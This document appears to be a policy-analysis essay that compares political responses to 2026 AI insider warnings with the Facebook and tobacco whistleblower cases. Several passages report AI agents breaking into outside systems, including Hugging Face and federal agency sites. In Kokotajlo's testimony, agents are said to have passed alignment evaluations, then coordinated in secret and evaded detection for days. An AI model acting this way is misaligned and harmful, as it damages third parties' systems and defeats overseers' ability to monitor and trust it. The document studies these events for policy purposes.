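Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI of every kind, and the same day Trump ordered federal agencies to use it. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists internal controls, audits and board oversight as the main commitments. The companies agreed to work with independent auditors, who would assess whether AI systems do what their designers intended. They also promised to work to stop their tools from hacking other systems, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Trump called the pact "morally binding", but no law enforces it.

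Trump and his officials said little about what had prompted the accord. Trump compared it to a constitution and called it "a form of protection". The vice president said the administration preferred to work with AI companies rather than regulate them, as Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*. David Sacks, who has advised Trump on AI, wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety thanks to the president.

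*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) described the accord as Washington's response to the most alarming run of AI safety failures so far. The Reuters report in The Straits Times cited the rogue agents at OpenAI and Anthropic, and local opposition to data centres five weeks before the midterm elections, as reasons for the accord. Neither account mentions Coxon.

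The reported terms fit that explanation. The promise about hacking addresses what the agents did over the summer, but nothing in the published accounts addresses Coxon's complaint that competition was driving companies to build AI they could not control. Basu summed up the terms as press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves". Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who had called for a slowdown seventeen days earlier, signed the accord and told reporters it was only "a start". It refers vaguely to future laws or regulations, so it doesn't rule out something tougher.

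Coxon's warning may still have helped bring about the meeting, even if the hacks determined what the companies signed there. In the week after the resignation, when members were pressing him for votes, House Speaker Mike Johnson suggested bringing Trump, congressional leaders and the companies together.

Another disclosure came out too late to affect the accord. On the afternoon of the signing, the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began breaking into outside systems. House Democrats used the report a month later.

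### Five dates and no enforcement

On October 4 Trump announced a task force to follow up the meeting, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. Daws (2026) explained in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* that the task force is meant to carry out the accord and that Clayton may allow the industry to set up its own organisation for safety and security standards.

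The accord set no dates. On December 3 the task force met with the six signatories and they agreed on some. Stan (2026) reported these dates from the White House statement in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

| Deadline | What each company promised |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
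| December 31, 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| January 31, 2027 | Try to convene independent directors to check whether the company is keeping to the accord |

The promises remain voluntary, and Stan noted that the auditors have no deadline. Auditors may also see only some of the relevant data. OpenAI's auditors reportedly saw data on only one week of the Hugging Face operation.

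The December 3 statement shows the same influence as the accord. The controls are meant to keep models from "access[ing] digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. That wording describes the July hack and the incidents that followed it. The deadlines in the table do not limit how fast a company can develop its next model.

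The task force is an office that meets, a more concrete result than either the August letters or the September floor attempts produced. But it is two months old and depends on a president who has called the idea of AI destroying humanity a hoax. Whether it counts as a lasting result will depend on what happens when a company misses a deadline.

### Ten hours in New York

Julie Menin, the speaker of the New York City Council, unveiled a package of AI bills on September 25, seventeen days after Coxon's posts. Gioino (2026), in *New York City writes bill to rein in AI*, described four main measures:

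- AI systems sold in the city would have to pass outside validation.
- They would have to carry a kill switch.
- Whistleblowers who reported violations would receive payment.
- New Yorkers could sue AI companies when jailbroken tools, meaning tools whose safeguards somebody has bypassed, harmed them.

Menin argued that a city should act when the federal government does not, and had taught a course on the subject at Columbia University called "When Cities Take the Lead". This fits Baumgartner and Jones's account, in which campaigners who get nowhere in one institution look for a friendlier one. Members of Congress had left to campaign, but the council could hold a hearing whenever its speaker wanted one. In Howlett's scheme, this was a discretionary political window.

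The hearing took place on October 5 before all 51 members, sitting as a Committee of the Whole for the first time since 2022. It lasted just over ten hours and included 106 speakers, according to BetaNYC's *NYC Council hearing transcripts*. The council had invited the heads of five companies. Anthropic sent Logan Graham, who runs its Frontier Red Team, and OpenAI, Google and Meta chose senior policy staff, as Chen (2026) reported in *NYC Council hearing to put AI risks in the spotlight*. SpaceXAI answered a subpoena but was not expected to send anyone.

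Former insiders spoke first. Coxon came voluntarily, and the council took the rare step of subpoenaing two others. Coxon said that on the current path humanity was "more likely than not" to lose control of AI (Gioino, 2026, *It's 'more likely than not' humanity loses control*). He gave no more support for that estimate than he had in September. But he also said that by the end of his time at Anthropic he was working to "automate" himself, and that AI was writing most of the code at the leading companies while people no longer checked it very carefully. This was firsthand evidence about a possible cause of accidents, and by Birkland's test of novelty it mattered more than anything in his posts.

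Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI in 2024, built his testimony around the Hugging Face hack. He said the agents had earned "reasonable-looking scores on their alignment evaluations" and then coordinated in secret, and that OpenAI took days to notice. He concluded that companies may believe they have fixed a problem when they have only applied "duct tape that will fall off later". Kokotajlo was not at OpenAI when this happened, so he was interpreting public facts as an expert, without inside knowledge. Explaining such an incident is probably the best use of a former insider, because legislators may see a hack as a security failure that a better password would have prevented, and someone has to explain why it bears on whether safety tests work at all.

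The third witness, Alex Turner, had left Google DeepMind in June after the company signed a contract with the Pentagon. He said the deal contained "no restrictions against killer robots or mass spying". Before the signing, he had sent Demis Hassabis, then DeepMind's chief executive, 25 pages of contract language and oversight measures. Hassabis passed them to two policy executives who, according to Turner, had not finished evaluating them when Google signed. Turner's account was the most specific of the three, with named people and a document, but it concerned military contracts, which the main measures in Menin's package did not address.

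Turner also put the chance of an AI takeover at roughly one in three. That estimate isn't directly comparable with Coxon's "more likely than not", which was about losing control, or with the 10 percent that Evan Hubinger of Anthropic had given in September, which was about everybody dying within a decade. Menin asked the four company witnesses how likely a catastrophe was and whether they had liability insurance for one. None could give a likelihood or confirm that they had insurance, according to EPIC, a privacy group whose lawyer also testified. The insurance question was clever because a city council can check whether a company holds a policy, which it can't do with a probability of extinction.

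No company testified when a Senate subcommittee heard William Saunders and three other critics in September 2024. New York took sworn testimony from both the companies and their former employees in a single day.

In a statement quoted by Chen, Menin said that "whistleblowers are why the world learned of the potential dangers of AI." But the New York City Council announced the companies' appearance as their first public testimony under oath "Since Recent Incident Reports", and Chen connected the hearing to a string of cases in which AI agents had broken into systems, including those of several federal agencies. Both the insiders and the incidents had an influence, which is clearest in the payments for whistleblowers and the kill switch, respectively.

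### What became of the city's bills

The US Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, sent the council its objections in Tomkowitz (2026), *Committee of the Whole Hearing on Artificial Intelligence Legislative Proposals*, which lists ten bills. Eight are numbered consecutively, from 2599 to 2606. The other two are numbers 161 and 504, which suggests that members introduced them much earlier and that Menin's package later included them.

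The Chamber argued that the definitions of terms like "AI model" and "chatbot" were broad enough to cover ordinary business software, and that several bills would require companies to meet standards nobody had yet written. It said that combining civil penalties, private lawsuits, whistleblower bounties and possible criminal penalties would create a serious risk of litigation. It also asked whether the city needed its own rules now that New York State had enacted the RAISE Act, a state law on AI. The objection to unwritten standards is fair, since a company can't estimate the cost of complying with them. The question about the RAISE Act is harder to judge, because a state law may leave a gap that the city wants to fill, and the Chamber had an obvious interest in fewer rules.

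The bills were still pending when the Chamber wrote on October 26, and the council does not appear to have voted on them by early December. It did pass other technology legislation in those weeks. *Julie Menin's surveillance pricing ban passes the council* (Tissera, 2026) reported on November 12 that the council had approved Menin's ban on using personal data to set what each customer pays, despite objections from companies such as Uber. The pricing ban gives consumers a benefit they can see on a receipt, while the AI bills offer protection against an event that may never happen in New York.

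Even if the council passes the AI package, it may have trouble keeping it. According to Gioino, Trump created a Justice Department task force to sue states over their AI laws, and its first target, Colorado, gutted its law five weeks after the suit. A city would have even fewer resources to fight such a suit.

### Irritation with the executives

In late October, lawmakers and White House advisers told Curi for *Washington's message to AI execs* (2026) that the leaders of AI companies were becoming a political liability. They had two conflicting complaints.

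One complaint was that executives talked too much about catastrophe. Senator Bernie Moreno, an Ohio Republican, wrote to Amodei to complain of his "panic-inducing commentary". Senator John Curtis, a Utah Republican, said he could hardly imagine a group more out of touch with ordinary Americans. Democrats were just as critical, but for different reasons. Representative Ro Khanna accused Sam Altman of asking the world to accept some bad outcomes in exchange for the technology's benefits, and Senator Chris Murphy wanted his party to campaign against the industry's political money.

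The other complaint was that the companies disclosed too little. Amodei attended the September 29 White House meeting but did not mention that Anthropic's models had been involved in incidents affecting government websites. The company told officials on October 8 and then published a blog post on a Friday evening. "They were hiding the ball," one official told Curi. Anthropic said it had briefed the White House and the agencies once its reviews were complete.

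Anthropic made things worse with its own AI safety bill. The draft would have overridden state AI laws, a step the company had broadly opposed, and it defined a catastrophe as an incident that caused 50 or more deaths. The threshold drew a backlash, although California's SB 53 uses almost the same one. A senior Anthropic official then walked back parts of the bill.

None of the officials Curi quoted criticised the employees who had resigned or spoken out. In September the company heads had given Coxon's warning some authority, but by October they had much less authority themselves. That loss could hurt insiders, since a senator who is tired of hearing about extinction from Amodei may not want to hear about it from his former staff either. It could also help them, because a committee has a stronger reason to ask former employees about incidents if the companies announce them late on Fridays.

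### Twenty signatures in October

The next occasion came when OpenAI fired three researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. The company had reportedly checked their personal phones and found that they had turned on disappearing messages in chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood Research, an outside AI safety group. OpenAI said it fired them for breaking rules on sensitive information. The researchers said they had never shared confidential information outside the company.

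On October 29, Representative Greg Casar and 19 other House Democrats wrote to Altman, as Constantin (2026) reported two days later in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*. They asked him to promise not to fire employees who share safety information. They also wanted OpenAI to keep its pause on its most capable models until independent oversight was in place. They set a November 13 deadline for answers to eleven sets of questions.

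The lawmakers objected that OpenAI had dismissed "apparent whistleblowers" while its security incidents continued. They also drew on the *New York Times* report of September 29 that two OpenAI employees had warned executives, months before the Hugging Face breach, that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives replied that testing had to be quick to keep the release on schedule. OpenAI did not mention any of this in its August 31 reply to an earlier letter from Casar.

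By Birkland's standards, this disclosure was much better than Coxon's. It was new, it concerned the cause of a real accident, and it showed that managers had known of the weakness. On the day of the letter, OpenAI gave the two employees some support by saying that its new monitors, when run over the old data, flagged the Hugging Face breach more than 30 hours ahead.

Yet only 20 members signed the October letter, 81 percent fewer than the 107 who had signed the letter of September 17 six weeks earlier, and fewer than the 29 who had signed the larger August letter. Signature counts are a crude measure, since a whole opposition party can easily support a call to cancel a recess, while the October letter put detailed questions to one company five days before an election. Some of the fall would have happened whatever members thought about AI. Still, a stronger disclosure attracted about a fifth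 of the support, which suggests that the state of the agenda mattered more than the quality of the evidence.

### Three bills after the election

Democrats won control of Congress in the November 3 midterms and will take over in January. In early December, three bills to regulate the most advanced AI models were in circulation. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compared them. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

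| Bill | Sponsors | Who would test the models | What sets it apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Lori Trahan (D) | Independent verification organisations | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Adam Schiff (D) | Independent verification organisations | A developer needs approval before releasing an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act, discussion draft | Don Beyer (D), Sara Jacobs (D), Celeste Maloy (R) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Limits on how fast capabilities grow; liability for a model's unintended actions against third parties |

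The FRONTIER Act shows how much had changed since September. The earlier version, which Trahan sponsored with the Republican Jay Obernolte, would have overridden state laws on AI development. The new one would create a regulator and leave stronger state laws in place, as would the other two bills. Hashim and colleagues consider this a remarkable shift in what politicians will accept. The change has left the bill without Obernolte's formal support, though Trahan says they are still talking.

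The contents of the bills suggest that both accidents and insiders' warnings shaped them. The liability rule in the SAFE AI Act covers models that do something unintended to an outsider, as OpenAI's agents did to Hugging Face, so no insider needed to suggest it. The bill would also let the Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISI, tell a company how fast its models may improve and how much human oversight it must keep. According to Hashim and colleagues, this would in effect allow the centre to ban fully automated AI research. Coxon had accused the companies of racing towards AI that improves itself, and the employees' July petition had asked the government to support pacing the technology. No accident had yet shown the danger of self-improving AI, so the idea for these limits came from people who thought about where the work was heading, many of them inside the companies.

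That does not prove the sponsors got it from Coxon. Amodei had also asked for a slowdown, and Bernie Sanders and Casar had announced their ban on superintelligence before the resignation. Still, their ban was the only proposal in September that dealt with the race between companies, and by December a bill with a Republican sponsor did too.

A select committee on AI was the other idea that remained from September. Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, had left the question open. His party will now have the majority to create one, but the senior Democrats who worried about losing jurisdiction are due to become committee chairs, so they have more to lose.

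### What the polls can and cannot compare

Only one question in these results was asked both before and after the summer. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on September 30, 53 percent of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, and 34 percent expected more good than harm. The pollsters described this as little changed from March 30. The Hugging Face hack, Coxon's posts and the company heads' call for a slower pace all came between the two polls.

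The same poll found that 73 percent were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, but a single poll cannot show whether that concern rose over the summer. The harm-or-good question is also limited because it asks about daily life. Someone can think that AI will spoil the job market and customer service without having any view on whether it will escape human control, and nothing that happened in September would change that answer. More people were worried about humans using AI to do harm (52 percent) than about AI agents doing harm on their own (33 percent).

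A Reuters/Ipsos survey of September 17 to 20, quoted by The Straits Times, found that 73 percent of people worry that AI companies have not done enough to prevent serious harm. The match with the earlier 73 percent figure is a coincidence, since the two questions differ. Results on the pace of development show how much the wording of a question matters.

| Pollster | Date | What people could say about pace | Result |
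|---|---|---|---|
| Reuters/Ipsos | September 17–20 | Slowing AI development would be good | 55% |
| Quinnipiac | September 30 | Stop until safety can be evaluated, or slow down | 30% and 47% |
| AP-NORC | October 8 | AI is developing too fast | 64% |

Opinion on slowing AI probably stayed much the same throughout, although support in the table rises by 22 points in ten days and then falls by 13. Quinnipiac offered four options on the pace of development, including a complete halt, which may have made slowing down look like the moderate choice. A mid-September CBS News survey, reported in *Will AI harm humans?*, also found that Americans wanted to slow development but not to stop it.

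These questions measured concern about AI, but none had people rank it against the cost of living or the war with Iran. The AP-NORC poll reported in Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) comes closest. About eight in ten adults thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. Few thought either party would handle AI better than the other, though 67 percent disapproved of Trump's record on it. If voters see no difference between the parties, a candidate gains little by talking about AI safety.

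There was also no sign that people had weighed the drawbacks and changed their minds, which is the next stage in the issue-attention cycle. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86 percent supported independent safety standards for AI companies even if these slowed development. This is a weak test, because slower AI development would not noticeably affect most respondents. A question that mentioned higher prices or Chinese companies getting ahead would be a harder test.

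### Did attention fade or move into bills?

Judging by the letters, Congress gave AI less attention in the autumn than in mid-September, and some of the remaining attention went to issues other than safety. In the first week of December, members of both chambers questioned Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, about whether the company's chips had reached China through a customer called Megaspeed. Hashim and colleagues expect many more hearings and subpoenas on that subject once Democrats take over. Committees can pursue a scandal with named people and possible crimes more easily than a forecast. The chip inquiry may leave them less time for AI safety, or it may lead them to examine safety too.

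On the pessimistic reading, events have followed the expected cycle. The alarm lasted a few weeks, the president offered a voluntary agreement that made action look less urgent, New York held a memorable hearing and moved on to other bills, and public opinion ended roughly where it had started. A bill demands little of its sponsor, and one of the three is only a discussion draft. All three will lapse when this Congress ends in January unless their sponsors reintroduce them.

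Hashim and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion from the same weeks, arguing that politicians' vague statements about taking action have become substantive bill text. Their newsletter, *Transformer*, favours regulation, so some of the enthusiasm is predictable, but the comparison with September supports them, since the Senate's main proposal had no published text then. A sponsor who only wanted news coverage would not need to work out who evaluates a model, who can stop its release and who pays when it damages somebody else's computers.

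The second reading fits Congress better, though it gives Coxon less credit than it seems to. The election changed who could expect to chair committees, and members who expected to be in the majority soon had good reason to draft detailed legislation. The hacks continued to provide examples, and the dismissals at OpenAI gave members a new grievance. Coxon's warning was one of several pressures on Congress, and the first after the hack to reach members of both parties at once.

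Neither reading fits public opinion well. Concern was high in every poll, but on the one question that allows a comparison, it had been just as high in March. If the warning never raised concern, there was no increase that could fade or lead to legislation.

President Trump, who prefers self-policing, could also veto the bills. Even if the new Congress passed the SAFE AI Act in its first month and Trump signed it, most of the act's measures would not take effect until 18 months later, in the summer of 2028. By then, Birkland's two-year period for judging Coxon's warning would be nearly over.

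## Frances Haugen and Facebook in 2021

Frances Haugen, a former product manager at Facebook, gave the *Wall Street Journal* thousands of internal documents, and the newspaper began publishing stories based on them in September 2021. In the roughly five weeks after her first television interview, on October 3, she testified to lawmakers in Washington, London and Brussels. The three legislatures heard much the same evidence at different stages of their work.

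| Legislature | Bill | Stage in September 2021 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Digital Services Act | Proposed nine months earlier, in committee | Law since 2022 |
| Britain | Online Safety Bill | Published in draft, with a joint committee examining it | Law since 2023 |
| United States | Kids Online Safety Act | Did not exist | Introduced in 2022, still pending in August 2026 |

The table suggests that a disclosure strengthens a bill already in progress and rarely prompts a new one. But a law can pass without being influenced by a particular witness, so the changes to each text after Haugen spoke are better evidence of her influence.

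### A planned sequence

Haugen had worked on misinformation and election interference at Facebook. According to the European Parliament's *Frances Haugen to MEPs*, she contacted the *Journal* shortly after the company closed her team following the 2020 American election. She therefore had months to prepare. The newspaper published first, without naming her. Her interview with CBS's *60 Minutes* revealed her name, and she testified before a Senate subcommittee two days later, on October 5. A whistleblower law group represented her, and a public relations firm handled the press. She reached London on October 25 and Brussels on November 8, and was due at the French parliament on November 10 (Walt, 2021, *‘Create a game changer for the world’*).

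Haugen and her advisers planned her appearances, so these look more like a campaign than a focusing event in Birkland's sense. The September publication fits his definition better because it surprised the company and the documents were new. At her London hearing, Haugen compared her case with an oil spill, saying that a spill does not make oil companies harder to regulate, whereas "the failures of Facebook are making it harder for us to regulate Facebook" (UK Parliament, *Corrected oral evidence*, 2021).

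Some of the attention to Facebook in October 2021 would have come without Haugen. On October 4, the day before the Senate hearing, a fault took Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp offline around the world for about six hours, and at the end of the month the company renamed itself Meta. Haugen's invitations also do not show that legislative attention rose, since all three legislatures were already holding hearings about online platforms.

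### What the documents showed

Some of the leaked research indicated that Instagram, which Facebook owns, damaged teenagers' mental health, particularly by encouraging eating and body image disorders. With other documents, on hate speech, Haugen could show how a true statistic misled people.

Facebook publicly reported a figure of about 97 percent for hate speech. Haugen explained to the British committee that this was the share of *removed* posts that software had found before any user reported them. According to the documents she had seen, the company removed 3 to 5 percent of all hate speech. If users post 10,000 hateful messages and Facebook removes 400, of which its software found 388 first, the company can truthfully report 97 percent while 9,600 messages stay up. Haugen put the removal rate for posts inciting violence at 0.8 percent.

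That number mattered because Facebook used engagement-based ranking, which puts the posts most likely to draw reactions, comments and shares at the top of the feed. Haugen said the company's research showed that this ranking favoured divisive and extreme posts, on the left and the right alike, because anger draws responses. A group with half a million members might produce 500 to 1,000 posts a day, of which only three would reach a member's feed, and those would tend to be the most provocative. According to Haugen, Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, had conceded in 2018 that such ranking was dangerous unless software could remove the harmful material, but the documents indicated that the software mostly couldn't do so.

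Haugen called this result a side effect of Facebook's choices and did not accuse the company of wanting it. She gave a few of her figures from memory, including an estimate that groups supplied about 60 percent of what people saw in their feeds.

The campaign group Avaaz wrote in *What Frances Haugen's revelations mean for the Digital Services Act* that the leak confirmed what researchers and journalists had been warning about for years. The leak was still partly new, because the documents contained the company's own measurements of problems that outsiders had suspected. In this respect, Haugen's evidence was closer to the OpenAI exit contracts of 2024 than to Coxon's forecast.

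### Brussels

The European Commission had proposed the Digital Services Act (DSA) in December 2020. The act would make the largest platforms assess and reduce the risks their services create, and open more of their data to outside scrutiny. In the autumn of 2021 the Parliament's Internal Market committee was still amending it.

Two of the negotiators spoke to Haugen before she testified: Christel Schaldemose, the rapporteur, who steered the bill through Parliament, and Alexandra Geese, who negotiated for the Greens. Their *Joint statement Alexandra Geese/Christel Schaldemose on the relevance of the Facebook leaks* called for further investigation. Schaldemose concluded from the files that large technology companies could not regulate themselves. Geese said the documents would make a stronger act possible, but also that talking to Haugen had confirmed her existing view.

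Haugen's arrival displaced a vote on the DSA planned for the same day, according to Walt. At the hearing, Dita Charanzová, a Czech liberal, pointed out that the draft would already force Facebook to re-establish a unit like Haugen's old one (Rogal, 2021, *EU’s Digital Services Act has potential to be a global gold standard*). She asked whether it was wise to leave Facebook to reduce the risks. Haugen replied that auditors paid by Facebook might go easy on it in the hope of being hired again. The final law still has platforms pay for their own audits, but it adds conditions on the auditors' independence.

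Haugen's advice most closely matched the negotiators' decision on a proposed media exemption, which would have limited platforms' power to moderate material from news outlets. Campaigners feared that disinformation sites would call themselves news. Haugen told the hearing that "every modern disinformation campaign will exploit news media channels on digital platforms". Table.Media's *DSA* (2021) reported that the negotiators rejected the exemption fifteen days after the hearing. EU DisinfoLab's *Disinfo Update 30/11/2021* (2021) reported that every political group except Schaldemose's Social Democrats opposed it.

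EU DisinfoLab, which had campaigned against the exemption, thanked Haugen and the journalist Maria Ressa in *The media exemption is now in the EUROPEAN MEDIA FREEDOM ACT*. This is fair evidence that Haugen helped, but it doesn't establish that she decided the matter, because digital rights experts were already lobbying members against the exemption before the hearing, though some of them cited Facebook whistleblowers. In Kingdon's terms, the experts were the policy entrepreneurs, and Haugen gave them a better argument. The victory was also incomplete, since a media exemption later returned in a separate law, the European Media Freedom Act.

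She had also warned against an exemption for trade secrets. Parliament's negotiators defeated a broad exemption in late 2021, according to People vs Big Tech's *European Parliament stands up to Big Tech* (2022), but the final law lets a platform object to a data request that would expose trade secrets. Outsiders cannot easily trace how that happened. In *Brussels takes on Big Tech*, Global Witness complains that the last negotiating session ran for almost 16 hours behind closed doors and that the public waited another 53 days to see the text.

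Patrick Breyer, the member who handled the bill for the Civil Liberties committee, argued in *Haugen testimony exposes EU‘s unwillingness to take back control* that the draft fell short of addressing Haugen's warnings because it gave users no right to anonymity and no protection against having their every action collected.

The DSA would almost certainly have passed without Haugen. Parliament adopted its position in January 2022 by 530 votes to 78, with 80 abstentions (Rogal, 2022, *European Parliament adopts position on Digital Services Act*). She probably added confidence at a time when the technology industry was spending more than €97 million a year on lobbying in Brussels. Geese told Walt that hearing this "from an insider, and an American" was encouraging Europe to go ahead.

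### London

Britain published its draft Online Safety Bill in May 2021, and a joint committee of both houses had been examining it since July. Haugen told the committee that the bill's omission of harm to society, rather than just to individuals, was a "grave danger" to democracy. She wanted large Facebook groups to provide their own moderators, and she wanted Facebook to publish data from its experiments on users.

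The committee's December 14 report moved toward Haugen's position. According to DIGIT, it recommended that the bill cover the potentially harmful impact of algorithms as well as content. Stephen Kinsella, who runs a group that opposes anonymous abuse, noted that a proposed code on safe design could cover recommendation algorithms and "frictionless sharing of content at scale", both of which were central to her testimony.

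However, others had asked for the same things. Perrin, Woods and Walsh (2021), in *Carnegie UK responds to the report of the Joint Committee*, observed that the emphasis on companies' systems, rather than on individual posts, matched their foundation's recommendations. They credited Haugen with having "raised the profile of this topic still further", and listed her alongside a change of ministers, several parallel inquiries and growing pressure to get on with the bill. Some of that pressure followed the killing of the MP David Amess on October 15, ten days before Haugen testified. His killing set off a debate about online abuse of politicians.

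Haugen was one of more than 50 witnesses the committee heard, Finextra reported. The others included Sophie Zhang, also a Facebook whistleblower, and the father of Molly Russell, a teenager who took her own life after viewing material about self-harm.

Haugen testified again in May 2022, this time on the bill itself. Yet the act passed in 2023 concentrates on illegal content and the protection of children, and contains no general duty to reduce harm to society. This omission mattered again after the Southport attacks of 2024, which led a Commons committee to investigate misinformation and harmful algorithms. Lewis Silkin's *Online safety, generative AI and misinformation* (2026) quotes that committee's finding that the act was "already out of date", chiefly because it did not deal adequately with generative AI. Haugen's evidence is much more visible in the 2021 committee's advice than in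 the act.

### Washington

Congress had no comparable bill to amend, and several members wrote new ones. Within two weeks of her testimony, senior House Democrats introduced the Justice Against Malicious Algorithms Act, which would have removed platforms' legal immunity in some cases where personalised recommendations contributed to serious injury. In December 2021 Senators Chris Coons, Rob Portman and Amy Klobuchar announced the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, meant to give outside researchers access to company data. Neither bill passed during that Congress.

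The Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA) lasted longer. Richard Blumenthal and Marsha Blackburn, who wrote it, led the subcommittee that had heard Haugen. They had asked Facebook for its research on children in August 2021, a month before the *Journal* published, so the leak strengthened an inquiry they had already begun. The bill's central provision, a duty of care, would require platforms to take reasonable steps against harms caused by design features such as endless scrolling. The bill addressed the part of Haugen's disclosure about children, but not the parts about hate speech, political violence and poorly moderated languages. Children fit Birkland's fourth attribute, which requires definable victims.

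Its progress has been slow:

- **February 2022.** Blumenthal and Blackburn introduced it.
- **July 2023.** The Senate Commerce Committee approved a new version, though some members wanted changes before a floor vote, Axios (2023) reported.
- **July 2024.** The Senate passed it by 91 votes to 3, and it died in the House.
- **June 2026.** The House passed its own version in a package of bills, by 267 votes to 117, without the duty of care, according to Axios' *House vote sets up Senate clash over kids' online safety* (2026).
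- **August 2026.** The Senate committee approved a version that kept the duty of care.

House leaders say that a duty of care would expose companies to many negligence suits and lead them to censor lawful speech. Speaker Mike Johnson raised the free speech objection in 2024. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, agrees that the bill would reward censorship, and critics warn that platforms might remove helpful material about eating or being gay out of caution. Blackburn calls the House version "toothless". The Record's *Kids’ online safety bill faces dim prospects of passage this session* reported that a deal was unlikely before the election but possible between then and the end of this Congress in January.

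Haugen's disclosure helped create the Kids Online Safety Act, but families kept it going long after the coverage had faded. The Record's history of the bill does not mention Haugen. It describes bereaved parents, one of whom had flown from Texas to Washington more than 20 times, who were pivotal in getting House negotiators to stop insisting on overriding state laws. The bill's sponsors also credited families after the August vote. In *Blackburn & Blumenthal Celebrate Commerce Committee Passage of Bipartisan Kids Online Safety Act* (2026), published by Senator Marsha Blackburn's office, they called it a victory for "the courageous families who refused to give up".

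### Starting a bill and finishing one

KOSA and the two other American bills are evidence against the idea that disclosures seldom start legislation. A senator can have a bill drafted within weeks of a new grievance. Passing it is harder, and the European and British bills had a large advantage at that stage. The Internal Market committee voted on its version of the DSA 36 days after hearing Haugen, while her evidence was fresh. KOSA first reached the Senate floor almost three years after her testimony, well past Birkland's two-year mark.

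Even so, a head start can't be the whole explanation. Senators introduced COPPA 2.0, an update to the children's privacy law, in May 2021, before Haugen's leak. The Commerce Committee approved it in 2023 alongside KOSA, which was introduced after the leak. The Senate passed the two together in 2024, but neither passed the House in that Congress.

The DSA and the Online Safety Bill probably fared better than the American bills because of their sponsors. The European Commission had proposed one and the British government the other, and both could keep their bills on the timetable. Neither American bill had a sponsor with that power over the House. If this is right, a disclosure is most useful when the people who control the timetable already want a law and are still arguing about what to put in it. One disclosure in three political systems is too little evidence to prove this, and American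 free speech law would have made a duty of care harder to pass under any sponsor. The pattern nonetheless recurs in the AI cases. Speaker Johnson, whose chamber let KOSA die in 2024, also declined to change the House calendar after Coxon's warning in September 2026.

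## Tobacco company insiders, 1994 to 2009

The American tobacco papers of the 1990s had their main effect in court, whereas Frances Haugen took her documents to legislatures that were considering laws. Between 1994 and 1996, two scientists who had worked for cigarette makers and a paralegal from a tobacco company's law firm revealed what the companies knew about nicotine. By the end of 1998, the industry had agreed to pay the states about $246 billion over 25 years. The federal government did not gain clear power to regulate cigarettes until 2009.

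### What the three insiders revealed

Victor DeNoble, a psychologist, ran a rat laboratory at Philip Morris from 1980 to 1984. *Written Direct Testimony of Victor J. DeNoble, II, Ph.D*, his evidence in a later federal lawsuit, describes the main experiment. Each rat had a tube in a vein and two levers, one that delivered nicotine and one that did nothing. The rats kept pressing the nicotine lever, and pressed it more often when he cut the dose. They stopped when he gave them a drug that blocks nicotine's effects in the brain. A drug that blocks its effects only outside the brain did not stop them, so they were pressing for nicotine's effects on the brain. After DeNoble presented this work in New York, a senior executive asked why he should risk "a billion dollar industry on rats pressing a lever".

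The journal *Psychopharmacology* accepted DeNoble's paper, but in July 1983 his managers told him to withdraw it. When the paper became public in 1994, Philip Morris denied both that the research had found nicotine addictive and that the company had suppressed the work (Los Angeles Times, 1994). There was some basis for denying the finding, since DeNoble himself says that rats work less hard for nicotine than for cocaine and that pressing a lever does not by itself prove a drug addictive. The denial of suppression is hard to believe, because the journal's editor said the company had forced the withdrawal (Deseret News, *Firm forced withdrawal of 83 study on nicotine*).

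Merrell Williams was a paralegal at a law firm in Louisville, Kentucky, that represented Brown & Williamson, the third-largest American cigarette maker. He sorted the company's papers and marked the sensitive ones. Between 1988 and 1992 he smuggled out thousands of pages under his clothes, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Merrell Williams Jr. dies at 72; former paralegal fought Big Tobacco* (2013). They included a 1963 memo in which the company's general counsel wrote, "We are, then, in the business of selling nicotine, an addictive drug". The Los Angeles Times' *Tobacco Firm Lawyers Try to Smoke Out Possible Mole* (1994) described other documents, including plans for hiding health research from smokers' lawyers and a 1965 report that animal tests had found smoke "weakly carcinogenic".

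Jeffrey Wigand was Brown & Williamson's head of research until the company fired him in March 1993. In a sworn deposition in November 1995, he said that the company's former chairman, Thomas Sandefur, had lied to Congress about nicotine and that the company's lawyers had concealed damaging research, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Tobacco Firm Chief Lied, Scientist Says*.

Wigand had already made many of the same charges in an interview for *60 Minutes*. Frank Lautenberg, a Democratic senator from New Jersey, had the transcript printed in the Congressional Record (Lautenberg (1996), in *Open Tobacco Hearings Are Needed*). In the interview, Wigand says that a staff lawyer rewrote the minutes of a research meeting to remove talk of a safer cigarette. Admitting that one cigarette could be safer would have implied that the others were dangerous. Lawyers for Brown & Williamson and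 Sandefur said Wigand's accounts of conversations with Sandefur were false.

Other informers came forward too. *Conspiracy Theory Tobacco Litigation* (1997) lists several, including a former shift manager at a cigarette factory.

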